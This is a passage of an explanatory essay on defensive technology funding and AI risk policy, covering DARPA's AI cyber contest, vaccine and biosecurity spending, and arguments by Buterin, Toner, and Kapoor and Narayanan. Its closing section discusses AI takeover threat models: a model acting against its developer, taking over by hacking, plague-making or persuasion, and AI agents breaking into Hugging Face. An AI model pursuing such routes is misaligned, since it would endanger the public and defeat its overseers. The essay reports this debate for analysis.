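Government spending in 2025 and 2026 partly confirms their worry. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, completed a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Such systems could greatly shorten T. But the federal cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff that year, and the administration later proposed cutting its 2027 budget.

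American spending on vaccines was just as inconsistent. In May 2025 health officials announced $500 million for universal vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses. In August they cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. A universal vaccine would be excellent if it worked, but mRNA technology had already produced a COVID-19 vaccine within a year. Britain was more consistent. It announced £1 billion for a network of biosecurity centres in June 2025 and more than £210 million for government cybersecurity in January 2026.

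Private money fills some of the gap. Balvi, an organisation Buterin helped create with a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, funds open-source work on air quality and vaccines. In 2024 the startup investor Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies that build defences, with an option to invest $250,000 in each, according to 80,000 Hours. But a company can't easily charge everyone who benefits from clean air in a public building. Buterin concedes that many defences lack a business model and is designing ways for large groups to choose which projects to fund.

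Defence may also need more central organisation than the word "decentralized" suggests. Governments bought the COVID-19 vaccines in bulk and decided who got them first. Switzerland is protected by its mountains, but it also conscripts its young men and has required shelters to be built by law since the 1960s.

A government that pays for air filters gains much less power than one that decides who may use a technology. People can refuse a vaccine or buy a different filter, but they can't use an AI model that officials have withheld. Disease monitoring is more worrying, because the same network could also track people. Buterin wants cryptography to keep individual data private, which would help if governments agreed to use systems that give them less information.

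### When the technology is the attacker

The adaptation buffer exists only when a capability has to spread from a careful developer to a dangerous user. If a frontier model acts against its developer's wishes, the model is itself the attacker, so the capability doesn't have to spread. L is then zero, and only defences already in place can help.

Toner acknowledges that her argument doesn't cover this case. People have long dealt with criminals using new tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Buterin tries to cover it. He suggests that an AI might take over by hacking computers, making a plague or persuading people to trust it, and he proposes a kind of defence against each. His list is reasonable, but an AI much smarter than people might find a method that isn't on it. In the same 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome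 from AI, such as extinction, at about 8% or 9%.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider this kind of catastrophe speculative. They expect organisations to give an AI important powers only after it has behaved well in less critical work, and they think secure computers would resist a rogue AI as they resist a human hacker. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly supports their view, since the company's staff could investigate the AI agents much as they would human intruders. But those agents were not superintelligent, and they had already broken in by the time staff investigated them.

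Some measures that help against human attackers could make an uncontrolled AI harder to stop. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend publishing models and making powerful AI widely available to defenders, but acknowledge this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, though that would come too late for models already published.
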